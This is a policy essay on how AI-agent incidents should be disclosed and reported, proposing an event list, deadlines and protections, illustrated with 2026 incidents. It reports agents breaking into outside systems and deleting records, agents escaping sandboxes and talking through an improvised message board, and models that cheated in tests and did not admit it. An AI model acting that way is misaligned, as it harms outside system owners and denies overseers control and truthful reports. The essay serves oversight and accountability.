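Developers should probably disclose the share of activity they monitor, though the case is close. Without that figure, readers would take ten unauthorized actions in the sample as evidence about all 200,000 orders. A criminal might find it useful to know that nobody at the company can investigate 8% of Stockhand's orders, but the figure does not reveal which customers are involved.

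Disclosure rules are hardest to set for internal agents. Publishing their exact permissions could help an intruder inside the company, and the public isn't deciding whether to buy them. But internal agents can still harm outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face. The public disclosure could state how many internal agents can reach the internet and what share of their activity the developer monitors, while the regulator receives the rest.

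Confidentiality should also end when the reason for it does. A developer could keep a weakness out of the public form until fixing it, then publish the entry with the dates of discovery and repair. Without such a rule, developers would have little reason to move anything out of the confidential column, and customers might never learn that a limit they relied on had failed for months.

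## When should an agent incident be reported, and to whom?

When an agent exceeds the limits disclosed to customers, people outside the company need to know soon enough to protect themselves. An incident rule must specify what triggers a report, when the reporting deadline starts to run, whether near misses count, who reads the report and what legal protection comes with it. Experience in other industries supports a fixed list of reportable events, a short confidential notice within days and a public account some weeks later.

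### What should trigger a report?

A rule can let the company decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, set a measured threshold such as a number of deaths, or list the events that require a report. Giving companies room to decide can go wrong, as it did with carmakers. US law requires them to give the regulator documents about safety defects, but the requirements did not make clear which documents counted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews nine US industries, describes how manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers and maintained that the problems were unrelated to safety. One manufacturer later issued a recall for the same problems.

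Numerical thresholds leave less room for dispute, but companies often don't know the numbers in the first days after an incident, and a high threshold excludes nearly all incidents. California's law mostly requires reports only for incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, it did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

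A list avoids both problems if everyone uses the same one. The National Quality Forum, a nonprofit, publishes a list of serious medical events, and more than half of US states have based mandatory hospital reporting on it. But many states changed the list, and *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that the differences make it hard to combine the states' figures.

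In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommended requiring reports of only a few narrowly defined, severe events at first and leaving the rest to voluntary reporting. They argue that broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with reports it cannot use. The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed a similar division, with mandatory reports for events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

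However, The Future Society's examples all involve extreme harm, so its proposal would probably have left Anthropic's incidents and the Hugging Face break-in to voluntary reporting. A list of a few kinds of behavior instead can be just as short and still include them.

Behavior alone would be too broad a test for whether an incident must be reported. Stockhand, an invented purchasing agent, took an unauthorized action in 0.05% of its orders. At that rate, a developer whose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day would have to report 5,000 events every day.

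### A list of events for agents

The list below requires individual reports only for the more serious events. Developers would include the others in their quarterly counts. The list is a proposal, and its dollar and head-count limits are guesses.

| Event | Needs its own report | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | An agent enters a system or account, or takes private data, without the owner's permission | A user deliberately orders the break-in |
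| Credentials | An agent uses a password or key that nobody gave it to reach other people's systems or data | An agent finds its own user's password and uses it to finish that user's task |
| Irreversible action | An agent pays, deletes or publishes without a required approval, affecting over $1,000 or 100 people | An agent makes a small unapproved purchase |
| Concealment | An agent alters logs, disables monitoring or hides its messages from an overseer | An agent leaves a failed step out of its summary |
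| Escape | An agent reaches a network, computer or other agent that its developer meant to keep it away from | Safeguards block the attempt, or testers asked for the escape |
| Serious harm | An agent causes death, serious injury or losses above $1 million, even within its permissions | An agent causes smaller losses within its permissions |

The first trigger depends on whether the system's owner gave permission, because the agent's instructions are a poor test. Anthropic had told its models to break into a fictional target, and in July it argued that attacking an external system was in line with that task, but the owners of the real systems had not given permission. Break-ins that a user orders belong in a different report, since the main question is who committed the crime. Anthropic already publishes reports on such misuse, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious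 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Without the last trigger, the list would miss harm that an agent does within its permissions. For example, an insurer's agent with full authority to cancel policies could wrongly cancel 10,000 of them. The list could also miss many small losses with a single cause. If a flaw overcharges 60,000 customers by $20 each, the total is $1.2 million, but no single error comes near the reporting threshold. The rule should therefore count all losses from the same flaw together. That wording is also clearer than the SEC's phrase "a series of related" events.

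Some gaps would remain. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Scanning alone would not trigger a report, although some owners of the other targets would probably want to know. Scanning is so common on the internet that requiring reports of it would produce far too many.

The list could also cover trivial events. Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices, but the $1,000 limit excludes that purchase. Concealment needs a narrow definition too, because most of the models that cheated in UK government tests did not admit it when asked. If all misleading answers counted, they would make up most of the reports the regulator receives.

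Tests in which a researcher asks a model to escape are harder to classify. In April 2026, a researcher testing an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos asked it to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message. The model did both and then built a way to reach the wider internet, according to KQED. Under this list, Anthropic would not have to report the escape, because the researcher asked for it, but would have to report the internet access unless the researcher had asked for that too.

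### When should the clock start?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident after becoming aware of it, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The act covers sectors such as energy, transportation and finance, but it left the details to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. More than three years later, when Gailmard and colleagues wrote, CISA had still not issued the final rule needed to put the duty into effect. Other federal deadlines are shorter, including 36 hours for banks and one hour for civilian agencies.

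Companies can meet such deadlines only if the first report is brief. Dixon and Frase report that federal guidelines for civilian agencies moved the search for the root cause to the end of the process so that agencies could send notices sooner. The same order makes sense for agent incidents, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had to revise their first explanations. An initial notice could cover what happened, when, which model was involved and whether the agent was still running. California's SB 53 already allows developers to amend their reports. A rule for agents should require a fuller account by a set date, because companies that report cyber incidents to the SEC do not always supply the missing details later.

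The rule also has to define when a company becomes aware of an incident. An automated alert is too early. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million, but a closer review found no new incident as severe as the four already known. Waiting for executives to decide is too slow, because they can take weeks. The reporting period could instead start when anyone responsible for running or monitoring agents has good reason to believe that a listed event has happened, whether or not they think it is important.

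OpenAI's responders reached that point on June 27, when they traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board. OpenAI had intended those agents to work separately, so this was an escape under the list. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A notice by then would have given officials a reason to ask questions before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, although OpenAI could not yet have named the victim and officials might have understood the messages no better than OpenAI's leaders did.

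If the reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It did not find the January break-in for about seven months. The rule should therefore also set a deadline, such as 30 days, for reviewing the records of every test that could harm outsiders.

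### Should near misses count?

Near misses offer far more opportunities to learn than disasters do. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting them. Since the 1970s, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and mistakes. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

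The Federal Railroad Administration copied the idea and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Participation has also been low among hospitals. Dixon and Frase found only 103 registered providers in a federal voluntary program, although the United States has 6,129 hospitals.

Other comparisons also suggest that voluntary systems miss a lot:

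| | Without a mandate | With a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital events in New York, around 1998–2003 | 176 voluntary reports | 11,028 mandatory reports |
| US crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance | 42 investigated, 2016–2021 | 522 recorded, July 2021 to May 2023 |

Both rows overstate the effect of the mandates. The voluntary hospital system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, while New York's mandatory system seems to have covered more. The number of cars with these features was growing, and a regulator investigates only some of the crashes it hears about. Still, the differences are so large that the mandates probably explain much of them.

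More reports do not necessarily improve safety. New York used its reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers that small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

Copying the aviation system for AI would be difficult. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete fiercely over technical information, and that some of the FAA's other voluntary programs depend on labor unions, which AI companies mostly lack. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report, because reporting can protect them from a license suspension. AI engineers have no such license, so protection from being fired might matter more to them. An AI reporting system should accept engineers' reports whether or not their employer has joined.

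Relying on voluntary reports alone would therefore be risky. Developers should have to report escapes even when nobody is hurt, because escapes leave clear evidence and can come before something worse, as OpenAI's did in June. A developer that reports an escape on time should face no penalty for the escape itself. Developers could count blocked attempts in their quarterly figures and voluntarily describe the most instructive ones.

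This would improve on what companies publish now. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its models had used various misconfigurations in its own test environments without compromising any outside system. It did not describe each misconfiguration. An engineer at another laboratory would want those descriptions in order to check for the same problems.

### Who should receive the report?

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to both teach an industry and punish its mistakes. People write more frankly when a report cannot lead to a fine, but the public also wants someone to answer for serious harm. The usual solution is to run separate systems. For agents, the listed events could go to a regulator, and voluntary reports of near misses could go to a body that, like NASA, has no power over the companies.

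One office should receive the mandatory reports, so that companies do not face dozens of overlapping requirements, as they do for cyber incidents. Wei and Heim describe a simpler arrangement for environmental spills, in which the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports and passes them to the right agency.

A single office could also connect reports from different companies. Hugging Face knew by July 16 that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose it was. OpenAI knew that some of its test agents had been communicating, but not that they had attacked anyone. An official with a report from each company might have connected the two before July 20.

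The office should also accept reports from users and victims, as California's already can. But most people will complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For agents, the deployer will often hear about a problem first, so it should have to pass listed events on to the developer.

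Different readers need the information at different times. A workable timetable might be:

| Time after discovery | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Victims the company can identify | What the agent reached and what to secure |
| 72 hours | The regulator, in confidence | The event, the model and whether the agent has stopped |
| 7 days | Other developers, through the regulator | The weakness and how to look for it, with no names |
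| 60 days | The public | The cause, the harm, the repairs and how thoroughly the company searched |

The first public account can wait because an early one may be wrong and can alert attackers to an unrepaired weakness. Sixty days seems long enough to prepare it. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it found the break-in, and Anthropic published its deeper analysis 47 days after identifying its first three incidents. A company could leave out an unrepaired weakness for longer, but it should have to disclose that it has done so.

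Developers already share some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement led to its July review, so the private arrangement does not seem to have prompted it.

Keeping incident reports permanently secret would be hard to justify. All 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access, though a few provide only summaries or anonymized reports. Outside researchers have used the FDA's public database to find drug risks that the agency might have missed.

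### What protection should a report bring?

Fear of lawsuits is one of the main reasons people give for not reporting. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report could not be used in a lawsuit. The real effect may be smaller, because the physicians were predicting their own behavior.

Mandatory reporting systems can work with less protection for those who report. According to Gailmard and colleagues, two of the FDA's systems shield health care providers from civil suits over their voluntary reports, but manufacturers, who must report, get no such shield. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers still file about 90% of the reports in one of the agency's main databases.

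Aviation's more generous protection would fit agents badly. It excludes accidents and crimes, and an agent that breaks into a computer may be involved in both. Extending it to those cases would let a company escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it. CIRCIA is a better model because it keeps the report itself out of court but leaves the company's ordinary logs and emails available to people who sue.

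A rule for agents could protect the 72-hour notice in the same way, and excuse honest mistakes in it that the company promptly corrects. The 60-day account would not get this protection, because by then the company has had time to check its facts. A company that reported late or knowingly lied would lose the protection. Victims could still sue over what the agent did.

Companies may still worry that reports will help people sue them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that mandatory reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part gives a company evidence that it acted responsibly. Both are probably right, because a record of a known flaw helps a company that fixed it and hurts one that did nothing.

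### Anthropic's incidents under three rules

The first rule is a materiality test. If Anthropic had been publicly listed throughout 2026, it would have had four business days to report an agent incident after judging it material to investors. The second rule is the event list with the timetable above. The third is a voluntary system, which is close to what existed, so its column gives the real dates.

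| | Materiality rule | Event list | Voluntary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finds the January break-in | August | By early March, with a 30-day review | August |
| Victims of the other three hear | No duty to tell them | July 25, if Anthropic can reach them | July 27, for the two it reached |
| A regulator hears of the three | July 30, if Anthropic judged them material on July 24; perhaps never | July 27 | July 30 at the latest |
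| The public hears of the three | The same as the regulator | September 22 at the latest | July 30 |
| The public gets the revised explanation | Only if Anthropic judged it material | September 22 at the latest | September 9 |

Except for the January break-in, the table assumes that Anthropic would have found the incidents when it did. On that assumption, the voluntary system did well, because the public heard six days after Anthropic identified the three incidents, while the event list would have let the company wait almost two months. But Anthropic was willing to disclose, and a competitor had just announced something similar. A less willing company could have kept quiet under the voluntary system, while the event list would have held it to the same deadlines as Anthropic.

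The materiality rule could have led to a report by July 30, the day Anthropic published, or to no report at all if Anthropic's lawyers had decided that a few hundred rows of data were trivial for a company of its size.

The event list would have left little doubt that all four incidents were reportable. In each, a model entered an outside system without the owner's permission and reached an internet connection that was supposed to be closed, which meets at least two of the triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 also deleted records, which Anthropic mentioned in its September account but not in its July one. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

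Earlier detection could have made the biggest difference. The same outside partner built all four tests, and each had a misconfiguration that left internet access open. If Anthropic had found the January break-in by early March, it might have fixed the problem before the next incidents in April. A report from OpenAI could also have helped. If the regulator had then warned other developers within seven days of June 27, Anthropic would have received the warning by July 4, 19 days before it began its review. Anthropic might have ignored an anonymous warning, but it acted within two days of the public one.

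### Should companies keep the decision?

Companies have good arguments for deciding for themselves what to report. They know the facts best, and a list of reportable incidents written for the agents of 2026 may not suit those of 2028 well. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Basic* when it refused to treat any single fact as decisive. Filling out forms also takes time from people who may be trying to stop an attack. Thierer warns that sweeping mandates can produce information that isn't very useful, and the government may not have enough people to read it. The US AI Safety Institute's budget for 2024 was only $10 million.

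A fixed list could also encourage companies to set looser limits. If a developer permits its agents to use any password they find inside the company, an agent that does so breaks no rule, and the developer has less to report. The public form on permissions would help because customers could see how much the developer allows.

The main argument against letting companies decide whether to report is that they must decide when they have the most to lose by reporting. They can also make an honest mistake, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that the test could continue. A list of reportable events would have required a report whether or not the staff understood what they were seeing. Thierer himself favors focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and a short list is closer to that than to the sweeping mandates he criticizes.

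Companies should still make the judgments that require inside knowledge, such as what caused an incident and whether an unlisted event deserves a voluntary report. But they should no longer be allowed to leave out a listed event because they consider it unimportant. The extra reporting would take little work if the first notice fits on a page.

The regulator should review the list every year. If nearly all the reports from one trigger are trivial, it can raise the limit. If a new kind of incident keeps appearing in the voluntary reports, it can add a trigger. California has amended its data-breach law several times in this way, for example to cover biometric data.

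California may soon revise its AI rules too. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his office announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Agencies could list agent events in those standards, but changing SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would probably require legislation.
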